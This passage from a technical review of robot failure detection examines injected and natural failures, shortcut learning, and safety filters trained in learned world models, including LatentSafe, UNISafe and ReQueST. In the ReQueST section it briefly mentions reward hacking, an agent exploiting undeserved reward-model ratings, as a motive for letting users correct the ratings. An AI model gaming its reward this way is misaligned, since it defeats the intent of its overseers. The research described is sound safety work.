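
If a model has learned what failure involves, it should recognise failures with a cause it never trained on. Xu and colleagues removed all the replays of one perturbation from the training data, trained two models on the rest, and tested both on failures of the missing type. The table combines their two test groups and shows how many failures each model gave a value above 0.5.

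| Perturbation left out | Failures tested | Released model | First retrained model | Second retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 67 | 48 | 22 | 27 |
| Weak grip | 56 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Contact oscillation | 32 | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrist tilt | 57 | 39 | 41 | 41 |
| Carry slip | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Learning transferred to early releases and weak grips, where the retrained models misjudged roughly half as many failures as the released model. This is probably because the gripper fails to hold the object in both cases, so training on one provides examples similar to the other. On wrist tilt, which has no similar failure among the six, the retrained models did slightly worse than the released model. The seven carry-slip failures are too few to interpret, and Xu and colleagues did not run this test for approach overshoot.

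This pattern is more consistent with a model that learned a few kinds of mistake than with one that learned failure in general. The evidence has two weaknesses. The training data could still include other perturbations of the same demonstrations, so the situations were not new. The test also includes only failures, so a model that lowered all its values would do well on it. The wrist-tilt result is evidence against a uniform drop, but AUROC on the omitted mistake type would have been more informative.

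### Calling every replay a failure

Xu and colleagues tested outcome checking most directly by leaving it out. They trained a model on the same 822 replays but labelled all of them failures, including the 580 that had succeeded.

On the failures it was trained on, this model looked better than CureWM, with a value optimism of 10% against 17%. But it also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, and the average gap between successful and failing actions was just 0.062. On the held-out failures, its value optimism was 58%, nearly twice CureWM's 30%, and its gap was 0.103 against 0.282. Someone who checked only the training failures would have picked the worse model. The 822 replays come from just 27 demonstrations, so the model may have learned to assign low values in those situations whatever the arm did.

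Xu and colleagues also trained two models with correct labels but without the 580 successful replays. They kept the 242 failures, so every perturbed run in the added data was a failure. These models had a value optimism of 43% and 49%, compared with 30% to 43% for the four models trained on the full data. A difference in this direction would be expected if models learn from the successful replays that a perturbation can be harmless. But the better of the two models was only 0.4 percentage points worse than the worst of the four, and removing 580 records also changes how often a model sees the rest of the data.

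All of these LIBERO tests use injected failures, made with the same six perturbations as the training data. This matters most in a comparison with natural failures. Xu and colleagues ran the robot's own policy for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 natural failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 injected failures, with the same number per task and the same successful replays. The gap between successful and failing actions was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. But the test used injected failures, which gave the second model an advantage. Xu and colleagues say the result does not show that natural failures are ineffective in general.

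An evaluation in a second simulator, RoboCasa, comes closer to natural failures. Its 225 held-out drawer and door runs appear to be a policy's own attempts, not perturbed replays. AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.839 when the training replays included drawer and door tasks, but only to 0.674 when they came from grasping tasks. If the test runs are the policy's own attempts, then including drawer and door replays helped with real policy errors. The set that included them was also larger, so the added tasks may not be the only reason for the gain.

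### The same repair on a physical arm

Xu and colleagues repeated the repair on a real arm that picks up a cup and places it, using Ctrl-World, a world model that predicts video but not value. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure, measured by distance between compressed versions of the images. Across two evaluations of 15 failures each, a model trained only on successes made 27 optimistic predictions out of 30, and CureWM made 10. Three volunteers watched the generated videos for the first 15 failures without knowing which model had made them. A majority saw a success in eight of the unrepaired model's videos and in none of CureWM's.

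Unlike the simulated data, the hardware data cannot be used to separate the injection from the outcome, because only wrist tilt produced any successful replays. In the 40 replays collected for the second evaluation, weak grip, early release and slip failed every time and wrist tilt succeeded every time, so the type of perturbation fully predicted the outcome. Ctrl-World is partly protected because it trains on camera recordings without success or failure labels, and to predict the video of an early release it has to show the cup falling. A detector trained on the same replays with one label each would not need to represent the fall. The repair was also specific to its task, since training on cup failures gave no benefit when the arm picked up cubes.

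### Generated clips that all show failure

*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) injects a real mistake by transferring the arm's motion from a recording of a failed run, the donor, into the opening scene of a successful run, the host. A world model then generates a video of what would follow. In the main experiment, a two-armed robot picks up a reel of electronic components, passes it from one arm to the other and places it on a stack. Software built on vision-language models labels each generated video by the event it shows, and people check the results.

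Santhosh and colleagues generated 108 candidate clips and selected 75 in which a failure was visible. In six of these, the failure differed from the one they had tried to transfer, and the label named the failure the clip showed. So the labels follow the outcome, at least as it appears in the video. But the selection left no generated successes for the detector to learn from. Training also used labels only from the moments when a failure was under way, so all 128 training targets from the 75 clips were "failing".

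In the added data, "synthetic" is a perfect sign of "failure". A detector that called every generated clip a failure and every real clip safe would get 361 of the 466 training targets (77%) right, missing only the 105 real failures. Those real failures limit the damage from this shortcut. They make up 45% of the failing targets, far more than the roughly 9% that was enough in the invented example of the blur and the slipping foot.

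Santhosh and colleagues tested detectors on a separate session of real recordings, with 41 clean runs and 33 runs containing 36 failures. These recordings have no traces of the generator, so a detector that depended on such traces would miss failures. The detector trained with generated clips missed fewer than the others.

| Training data | Safe targets | Training updates | Failures caught | Average precision | Clean runs with an alarm |
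|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only, balanced | 105 | 135 | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real only, more safe examples | 525 | 400 | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 233 | 295 | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

The test shows a benefit and no harm, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The two detectors trained without generated clips used the same real failures and differed only in the number of safe examples and the length of training. Those differences alone raised the number of failures caught from 21 to 28, a larger gain than the increase from 28 to 33 that came with the generated clips. Santhosh and colleagues also corrected some test labels and excluded some recordings after inspecting false alarms. All the detectors were tested on the same final set, but such corrections can favour whichever detector's alarms prompted them.

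A detector that does well on real video may still have learned the generator's traces. It could have learned the real signs of failure as well, and only those would matter on real recordings. Testing it on generated videos of successful runs would show whether it relies on the traces, just as pasting in familiar objects would for the road-hazard detectors. The method could produce such videos. In a second experiment with three other tasks, Santhosh and colleagues added "host-motion controls", in which the world model regenerates a scene with the host's own motion. The detectors' results on real recordings improved in five of six comparisons and did not change in the sixth. The paper does not report how the detectors responded to generated successes.

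A different safeguard is to measure whether synthetic failures look unusual. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) applies automatic checks to real successes and generated failures. The two groups scored in a similar range for smoothness and visual consistency, which rules out crude artifacts of the kinds those scores measure. A neural network trained to separate the groups could still find a difference that the checks don't detect.

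### From simulated to real recordings

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) concerns runs in which the robot does something sensible but not what it was told. Grislain and colleagues create these failures by changing the instruction, for instance from "lift the red block" to "lift the blue block", and leaving the recording as it is. Because successes and failures use the same recordings, a detector can't tell them apart by an injected motion. But a detector trained only on simulated recordings may still depend on the look of the simulator.

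The detector reached about 90% accuracy in the simulator where it trained. The real-world test used 276 recordings, half with the right instruction and half with a wrong one. With two camera views, the detector trained wholly in simulation was right 62% of the time. Its recall was 32%, compared with 75% for the underlying model before any training on failures.

The paper is inconsistent about which class counts as positive, so this low recall can be read in two ways. The text says that the detector struggles to recognise real failures, which would make failure the positive class. But the paper defines a positive example as a recording that matches its instruction, which is a success. Under that definition, the detector rejected 94 of the 138 real successes and caught 127 of the 138 failures, so most of its errors were false alarms. The paper's discussion of other models' results in simulation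 also uses this reading. Under either reading, the detector was worse at recognising one of the two classes in real recordings than in simulated ones.

Grislain and colleagues also report that the detector found 89% of failures in a set built with *AHA*'s recipe in a different simulator, although it had never trained on that kind of failure. All 400 examples in the set are failures, so a detector that always output "failure" would score 100%. If this detector tends to output "failure" whenever images look unfamiliar, as it may have done on real recordings, that tendency accounts for part of the 89%.

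Grislain and colleagues also retrained the detector's final classification layers on real recordings. Accuracy rose to 74% when they used only real recordings, but only to 68% when they added simulated ones, a difference of 16 recordings out of 276. They suggest that simulated data can interfere with learning patterns that matter in real recordings.

Wang and colleagues' chemistry benchmark shows a similar loss entirely within simulation. Their detector was right about 91% of the time in laboratories like those it trained on, and 71% with new objects and new scenes. The general-purpose model they built it from improved slightly on the new scenes, from 60% to 63%, so those scenes were not harder in themselves. Training on injected failures therefore added 31 percentage points in familiar scenes but only 8 in new ones. Their matched pairs kept the scene from predicting the label, but the detector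 still depended on the kinds of scene it knew. Wang and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic data, and they name the visual differences between simulated and real laboratories as a limitation.

Training on constructed failures can nonetheless help on a real robot. *Guardian* (2025) used a vision-language model to check a robot arm's work. Fine-tuning the model on constructed failures improved the arm's results, most of all in runs that the experimenters disturbed. Without fine-tuning, the model was so poor at telling success from failure that using it worsened the arm's results in undisturbed runs. Even the fine-tuned model accepted a grasp that had missed the plate.

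### Letting physics decide the outcome

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) changes the conditions of each run and lets the simulator determine the outcome. He doesn't edit labels, because a detector trained on edited labels "learns to recover the injection rule rather than a real failure signature". Two simulated arms pass a cube between them in one task and insert a peg into a socket in the other. Before each run, a program shifts and turns the object slightly and picks a random friction. A scripted controller then performs the task.

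Bedi studies silent failures, which the robot logs as successes. For each task, he kept 500 runs that had passed a simple check of the arm's joint data. The simulator's record of where the object ended up showed that 238 of the cube runs and 159 of the peg runs had failed. He trained one detector on the speeds of the arm's joints and another on the object's position and size in the final camera image. On 150 test runs per task, the joint detector found 97% of the cube failures and 65% of the peg failures, while the camera detector found 99% and 94%.

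These labels are correct by construction, and nobody scripted a mistake into the arm's motion. Even so, Bedi attributes much of the joint detector's success to the simulator. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, a summary of joint speed averaged 0.8598 in successful runs and 0.8608 in failed ones. The simulator adds no sensor noise, so its runs are nearly identical and a difference of about 0.1% is easy to detect, but the sensor noise on a real arm would hide it.

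In the peg-insertion task, the arm's motion revealed the disturbance. The scripted controller is given the peg's exact position and steers towards it, so the arm moves differently when the program has shifted the peg, and the size of the shift is related to whether the insertion works. A detector that reads joint speeds can infer the shift from the arm's path without any information about how the peg ended up. This is the same mistake as learning an injected wobble, even though the labels here came from physical outcomes. If the robot had to find the peg with a camera, its motion would reveal the shift differently or not at all.

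Bedi proposes realistic sensor noise and learned controllers for the next version. He also wants a disturbance that moves the object within the gripper without changing the arm's motion, so that the injection doesn't show up in the joint data. The study covers two tasks with one random seed, and all failures in the peg task are of one kind. Its camera detector's task is easier than a safety critic's because its input includes the object's final position, when the outcome is already settled.

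## Safety filters trained inside a learned world model

A safety filter has to replace a dangerous action before the damage happens, so it needs a prediction of what the action would lead to. Several recent filters get this prediction from a world model, and their safety critics learn entirely from the futures it predicts, which researchers call imagined. An imagined crash damages nothing and nobody has to script it, but the critic also learns from imagined futures that could never happen.

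### How LatentSafe trains its critic

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduce LatentSafe, a filter for failures that are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe in equations, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. Its world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and learns from recordings of the robot how z changes with each action. A classifier ℓ(z) then learns from labelled recordings to output a positive number for a safe state and a negative number for a failure. (In ReQueST, by contrast, people label the imagined trajectories themselves.)

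The classifier only recognises a failure that has already happened. The critic V(z) has to look ahead, and it should satisfy a safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

Here a ranges over the available actions, z′ is the next state that the world model predicts, and E is the average over the model's random predictions. The score V is the lower of how safe the state is now and the best score the robot can reach at the next step. Repeating this calculation at each step makes V the lowest value of ℓ along the best future available to the robot. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

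A high score therefore means safe, the reverse of the scale that Srinivasan and colleagues use. V measures how close the robot comes to failure and is not a probability. The filter uses the sign of V as its prediction.

Because V uses the minimum of ℓ over time, a later recovery can't cancel out a failure. Suppose the values of ℓ along a future are 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.9. Their average is 0.4, which would count as safe, but V is −0.4.

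For training, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted version, which ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

With γ close to 1, this is almost the same as the first equation. Each round of training starts from a recorded observation, and the world model predicts what happens next. In the car experiment described below, Nakamura and colleagues stop the predictions after 25 steps, before they drift too far from the recordings. These predictions are used to train both the critic and a fallback policy, which picks the action that leads to the highest-scoring next state. At runtime, the filter predicts one step ahead for each action that the robot's task policy proposes. If the predicted state scores above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

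This works well when the recordings cover the situation. In a simulation of a car avoiding one obstacle, with 2,000 recordings of random steering, the critic misjudged 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a critic that had the exact state and physics. In a second simulation, a robot arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. It knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 runs without a filter and in 10 of 50 with LatentSafe.

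Nakamura and colleagues also trained a critic in the same world model using Srinivasan and colleagues' recursive target. It allowed 14 failures at a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced the failures to 11 but left 35 of the 50 runs unfinished.

On a real robot arm, LatentSafe had to keep an open bag of Skittles from spilling. The recordings included 150 deliberate spills. When the filter supervised a policy that tended to grasp the bag by the wrong end, the number of runs with spills fell by 64%, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in a spill.

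### When no recording shows the failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the weakness of this method with a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. None of the recordings used to train the world model show the car entering the rectangle, so when a sequence of actions takes the car into it, the model predicts that the car is suddenly somewhere safe.

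In the earlier row of numbers, such a jump would replace the −0.4 with another high value, and V would be 0.3. Taking the minimum over time preserves any failure in the imagined future, but this future contains none. The critic learns that the rectangle is harmless because the generator left out a failure that would really happen.

World models can make several errors of this kind. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained one on 200 simulated control tasks and found three:

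- The model can misread the scene before predicting anything. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may reproduce the walls of a different maze from its training data.
- It can ignore the action and predict much the same future whatever the robot does.
- It can predict something physically impossible, such as the ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang did not train safety critics, but we can infer how these errors would affect one. The first would make the critic evaluate the wrong scene. The second would make it score every action about the same, leaving the fallback policy no basis for choosing. The third is the error in the car example.

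Gaps in the data can also make a critic too pessimistic. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting critic classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. When the data lacks failures instead of escapes, the critic is too optimistic.

### Counting uncertain predictions as failures

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, adds a second kind of failure to the critic's training. Besides the failures that the classifier recognises, it counts any transition about which the world model is too uncertain. (RAMBO, another method, makes the world model itself pessimistic.)

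To measure the uncertainty, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of five or ten small networks on the same recordings, each from a different random start, to predict the next latent state. The networks make similar predictions where recordings are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where there are no recordings to constrain them.

Each network k outputs a probability distribution fₖ over next states. The disagreement score compares the spread of the pooled prediction with the average spread of the separate ones:

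u = H(average of the fₖ) − average of H(fₖ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score u responds to missing data but not to ordinary randomness. If the outcome of an action is random but well documented, all the networks predict the same broad distribution, so pooling their predictions does not change the entropy and u is 0. If ten networks make equally narrow predictions that do not overlap, u is ln 10, about 2.30.

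Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to set ε, the threshold above which disagreement is too high. This statistical method uses held-out data to set a threshold with a known error rate. In an experiment with stacked blocks, they held out 100 runs and found, for each run, the disagreement level that 95% of its steps stayed below. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. If a new run comes from the same source as the held-out runs, there is at least a 95% chance that at least 95% of its steps will stay below ε.

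That guarantee only limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not establish how many unfamiliar transitions will exceed the threshold, because Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of such transitions for calibration. They could have required every step of a run to stay below ε, but in practice this gave thresholds so high that unfamiliar transitions passed as familiar.

Finally, they replace ℓ(z) in the Bellman equation with

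min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. When the imagined car jumps out of the rectangle, the networks should disagree about where it lands. The jump then counts as a failure, and the minimum over time carries the low score back to the states that lead there. At runtime, the filter overrides an action if the disagreement is above ε or the critic's score is too low.

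A simpler check would measure how common the predicted state is in the recordings. It would miss the jump because the car lands in an ordinary place and only the transition to it is unusual. Seo and colleagues tested both approaches on a car whose recordings contained no failures, so a filter could recognise danger only by its unfamiliarity.

| Uncertainty check | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states caught |
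|---|---|---|
| Density of the predicted state | 99% | 56% |
| Density of the state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Total ensemble uncertainty | 88% | 97% |
| UNISafe's disagreement score | 93% | 95% |
| Same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| Same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |

The density check on the predicted state has a true negative rate of only 0.56, so the critic classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. (Seo and colleagues evidently count safe states as positive, since raising the threshold raises the true positive rate.) Including the action in the density check recovers most of the loss. The last two rows show that the critic is sensitive to calibration, since it misses more than half of the unsafe states when the threshold is only 0.3 too high.

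### Plucking a block from a stack

In the block experiment, which is a harder test, a simulated arm has to pull out the middle block of three so that the top one comes to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. A run counts as incomplete if time runs out before the arm succeeds or fails.

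| Filter | Success | Failure | Incompletion | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Unfamiliarity only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with density check | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |

The "unfamiliarity only" filter was trained only on successful runs and treated everything else as a failure. It did about as well as LatentSafe, which was trained on recorded failures but did not account for uncertainty. UNISafe, which uses both recorded failures and uncertainty, had clearly fewer failures than either.

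Per 1,000 runs, UNISafe had about 100 fewer failures than LatentSafe and 40 more successes, but also 70 more incomplete runs. It overrode five times as many actions as LatentSafe. The variant with total uncertainty, which also penalises ordinary randomness, had 20 fewer failures per 1,000 runs than standard UNISafe, but 180 fewer successes. The difference of 20 failures could be chance, since it is only slightly larger than the standard error.

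Seo and colleagues then tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, which involves removing blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

### An ensemble can agree on the wrong answer

UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing whenever the world model is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026) object in *When World Models Lie* that the networks can agree and still be wrong. The networks learned from the same recordings, so any gaps or outdated information in those recordings affect all of them.

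Cao and Bansal demonstrate this with a simulated car on a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the 1,500 training recordings. The world model and every network in the ensemble still predicted the old speed. The disagreement score was no higher inside the patch than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The networks' predictions agreed because the car's position and steering were not unusual, and only its response to the steering had changed.

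LatentSafe also crashed, as did ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold by comparing the critic's score with the target computed from the next step. ACoFi detected no discrepancy for several steps after the car entered the patch. Its critic had been trained on the same wrong world model, so the comparison tested only whether its scores were consistent with each other.

Ensembles may also fail when the environment has not changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer, the family of world models that UNISafe uses, on four simulated tasks, including running and balancing a pole. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead, then replayed the same actions in the simulator to measure the prediction error.

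From familiar starting states, the error grew steadily but the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, the disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, while the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions drift back towards states common in its training data, where the networks agree. Their evidence for the drift itself is a set of two-dimensional plots, which they present as observations rather than proof.

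UNISafe has some protection against the second pattern because it marks an imagined future as a failure if even one step is uncertain. If the disagreement crosses the threshold at the start, the future still counts as a failure even if the disagreement later falls. The first pattern is more dangerous because no step looks uncertain.

Berger and colleagues also found that the model consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave, probably because the agent was doing well in the most common states in its data. They did not test safety critics, but the recordings used to train a critic can also be mostly of safe behaviour. In Seo and colleagues' Jenga recordings, for instance, only 90 of the 720 runs were failures. With such data, the same drift toward common states would tend to move imagined futures away from failure and make a critic too optimistic.

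Hansen and Wang's results look more favourable. They tested three warning signs, including how much the predicted state varies when the model starts from different random noise. Across 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each sign's correlation with the model's error was about 0.80 in absolute value. This is compatible with Berger and colleagues' results, because Hansen and Wang compared different sequences, while Berger and colleagues followed the error over the course of each prediction. A signal can separate easy sequences from hard ones and still fail to rise as a single prediction goes wrong. The held-out sequences also came from the training tasks, with unchanged physics, so they contained nothing like the slippery patch.

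### Correcting the critic with observed errors

At each step, Cao and Bansal's own filter directly measures the world model's prediction error, which is the distance between the state the model predicted and the state the encoder infers from the new camera image. The filter then draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on recent errors, and searches the ball for the state with the lowest critic score. It uses this worst score to decide whether to intervene.

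The radius adapts to how well it has been working. It is a quantile of the past errors, chosen so that a share αₜ of them exceed it. After each step, the filter updates this share:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05, so αₜ falls by 0.04 after each miss, which widens the ball, and rises by 0.01 after each hit. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. They also set a cap from held-out runs, much as UNISafe sets its threshold, to keep the search near the predicted state.

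The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery patch. The ball grew, the worst score fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

In the next test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. Cao and Bansal then made the world model less accurate by changing the length of its time step or feeding it old camera images. UNISafe now failed least often, but it left many runs unfinished because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar and intervening until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. It also left more runs unfinished than before, which Cao and Bansal attribute to a task policy that had never learned to resume after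 an interruption.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each filter in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. A filter counted as rescuing a failed throw if its intervention prevented the failure.

In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many throws. When the replayed action was a sudden jerk, LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the new filter did well. UNISafe can detect a jerk because it is an unfamiliar action. In the third condition, the camera images were ten steps (about two thirds of a second) old, and the best of the older filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one. In a run that Cao and Bansal examined closely, UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold throughout, probably because an old image still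 looks familiar.

These runs do not show whether UNISafe would stall on the real arm, because the replayed actions were fixed in advance and did not change when UNISafe intervened.

The filter also has a weak statistical guarantee. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the error will exceed the radius on no more than 45% of a run's steps plus 17 additional steps, or 62 steps in a run of 100. This assumes that the run resembles the held-out ones, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can break the assumption by taking recovery actions that those runs do not contain.

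A deeper limit is that the method needs to observe an error before the danger arrives. With the slippery car, there was time to correct because the patch began before the obstacle. If the first wrong prediction is about the crash itself, the correction comes too late.

It also keeps the original critic, so searching the ball for a low score helps only if that critic gives low scores to some nearby states. In the rectangle example, the critic has learned to score the whole area as harmless, so a small ball would contain no low scores. If the encoder encodes a new hazard as something familiar, the predicted and inferred states may match even though both are wrong. Cao and Bansal did not test either case, but both follow from how the filter works.

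### When unfamiliar states are safe

Unlike the other synthetic failures described so far, UNISafe's extra failures are transitions labeled "failure" because the recordings contain too little about them. Nothing goes wrong in them, even in the imagined future. The critic therefore learns partly about the hazard and partly about where the data were collected.

The second lesson is useful if people avoided a place because it was dangerous, but misleading if they simply never went there. Seo and colleagues encountered this problem in their simplest experiment, where the recordings of the car end at the edges of a square and the area outside is safe but unfamiliar. With the uncertainty penalty, the critic would have treated driving out of the square as a failure, although it is a good way to avoid the obstacle. Their training program therefore reads the car's true position from the simulator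 and switches off the penalty outside the square. A robot with only camera images could not make this exception, and its designers would need to know in advance which unfamiliar places are safe.

In the block experiment, LatentSafe and UNISafe learned from the same recordings and differed mainly in the uncertainty penalty, so the penalty is the likely cause of the rise in incomplete runs from 1% to 8%. Whether the penalty is still worth using depends on the task. An arm that stops halfway has usually done no harm, and Cao and Bansal make the same point about their own filter.

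Seo and colleagues also propose that the robot halt and ask for human help when even the fallback action leads to an uncertain prediction. In the Jenga experiment, a block of a new colour did not trigger a halt, but larger changes to the scene did. Halting is reasonable for an arm at a table but would be much riskier for a car in fast traffic.

More data would reduce both kinds of error, since the critic would face fewer unfamiliar states. Hansen and Wang used their model to choose which data to collect. The model predicts the results of several action sequences, and the robot carries out the one whose prediction looks least reliable. With 50 such runs on each of ten new tasks, the model's planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs by experts or human players raised it to 0.362, while random actions lowered it to 0.228. These runs were all simulated. On a real robot,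 the least reliable predictions may well concern falls and collisions, so collecting the missing data could mean causing the failures engineers wanted to avoid.

Extra data may not help if the latent state leaves out the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block placed at random. The block was visible in the camera images, but their world model's encoder, trained to predict its own next latent state, gave almost the same output wherever the block was. A filter that uses this output has to treat a safe push and a collision alike.

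Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels to train a filter. The first trains a classifier on the finished world model, the second adds the labels to the world model's own training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. Unlike LatentSafe, these filters learn from outcomes in the simulator rather than from imagined futures, and they have no uncertainty penalty. Mootz and colleagues calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

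They also calculated the overlap, which measures how well a latent state separates safe actions from dangerous ones. They grouped similar states and actions and counted the safe actions that shared a group with at least one dangerous action. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse all of these safe actions to avoid accepting any dangerous action in the data.

| Use of safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
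|---|---|---|---|---|
| After world-model training | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| During world-model training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| In a separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The first filter refused nearly a third of safe actions because it could not tell where the block was, not because of unfamiliarity. It could meet its 2% target only by refusing more actions everywhere, and it still accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Most dangerous actions in this maze involve the walls, which the filter could infer from the ball's position. It did well on those, which kept the overall rate at 1.8%. A filter calibrated on failures in general can therefore have a much higher error rate on one particular hazard.

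With the separate encoder, the ball reached its goal as often as with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. However, this filter allowed wall collisions in 6% of runs, compared with 1% and none for the other two filters. The comparison covers one maze and one world model, so the advantage of a separate encoder may not carry over to robot arms or cars.

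## Imagined trajectories labelled by people

The safety filters in the previous section use a learned classifier to decide which imagined states are failures, but a person can make that judgement instead. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that generates trajectories (sequences of states and actions) for a user to label step by step. It was an early attempt to quantify the trade-off between realistic and informative examples, using a parameter λ.

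ReQueST trains a reward model, not a safety critic. The model classifies each step as good, unsafe or neutral and converts the class into a reward, but it does not estimate the chance of a later failure. A planner looks ahead by adding up the predicted rewards along possible futures. A critic could still take its failure labels from such a model.

### How ReQueST chooses its questions

ReQueST starts from recordings of an agent's behaviour, which in these experiments was mostly random. It fits a generative model that assigns every trajectory τ a probability p(τ). This is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each next state, given the state and action before it. A search then looks for the trajectory that maximises

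J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

J measures how useful a label would be, and the second term penalises trajectories that are improbable under the generative model. When λ is zero, the search maximises J alone, and a large λ keeps it close to recorded behaviour. The user labels the steps of the resulting trajectory, and the reward model (an ensemble of four networks) trains on all the labels collected so far. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model's predictions.

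Each round produces one trajectory for each of four versions of J:

- **Uncertainty.** J is the disagreement among the four networks. The formula is the same as for UNISafe's disagreement score, but the networks predict labels instead of next states.
- **Predicted reward.** The search looks for behaviour that the reward model rates highly, so that the user can correct undeserved ratings. An agent would otherwise learn to exploit them, which is known as reward hacking.
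- **Predicted danger.** J is the predicted reward with its sign reversed, so the search heads for states that the reward model rates as unsafe.
- **Novelty.** J is the distance from the trajectories that the user has already labelled.

The search for predicted danger generates synthetic failures, but the user decides whether each one really is a failure. If the reward model has learned to treat some flaw in the generated images as a sign of danger, the search will tend to produce trajectories with that flaw, and the user can label the harmless ones neutral. Safe and unsafe examples also come from the same generator, so the reward model can't use the most obvious shortcut, which is to tell them apart by their source.

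How much this search helps depends on the task. In Car Racing, a top-down video game that rewards a car for covering new road, the agent's score fell most when Reddy and colleagues removed the danger-seeking version of J. In a simple navigation task, removing it did not hurt performance. The search also targets only dangers that the reward model already predicts, so a new kind of hazard has to turn up in some other way first.

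### A trap that the agent never visits

In the navigation task, a point moves at most 0.01 per step across a unit square. During training it starts in the lower left corner, close to its goal, and rarely gets near a trap in the upper right. In the test it starts in the opposite corner and has to go around the trap.

ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and the resulting agent never entered one. Two baselines learned from labels on real movements in the training environment, where one followed the current reward model and the other moved at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

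ReQueST could learn about the trap without visiting it because each query was a single imaginary jump from the starting point to anywhere in the square. A jump of length 1 is physically impossible, since the agent would need at least 100 steps to cover that distance. But the label was still correct because the simulated user looked only at where the agent landed. An impossible event can therefore be a good training example if the label depends only on the final state.

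The comparison strongly favoured ReQueST because the baselines could not get labels for places they had never visited. When Reddy and colleagues let a baseline get labels for random points anywhere on the map, it also learned, but more slowly. Most of ReQueST's advantage therefore came from being able to get labels for the trap at all. When they started the agents in the training corner at test time, ReQueST did no better than the baselines. The navigation task also used hand-written dynamics, so the result does not show how errors in a learned world model would affect the method.

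### The weight on realism

Reddy and colleagues varied λ in three tasks. In the strictest setting, λ = ∞, the search chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model generates the rest.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Training on 5 to 9, test on 0 to 4 | An intermediate λ |
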